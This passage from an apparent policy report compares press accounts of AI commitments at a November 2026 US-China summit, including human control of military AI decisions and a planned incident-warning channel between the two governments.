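Accounts of the November 19 summit differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made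 by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen talks counted as the promised November exchange, and neither government appears to have announced by November 21 that the incident channel was working. The United States imposed new limits on chip sales to China just before the summit, which may make further progress harder. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

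None of the announced measures limits what either country may build or lets either inspect the other's laboratories. But once the channel works, each government will be able to warn the other directly about a dangerous project and ask for an explanation. A government that attacked without first trying the channel could hardly claim that force was its last resort.
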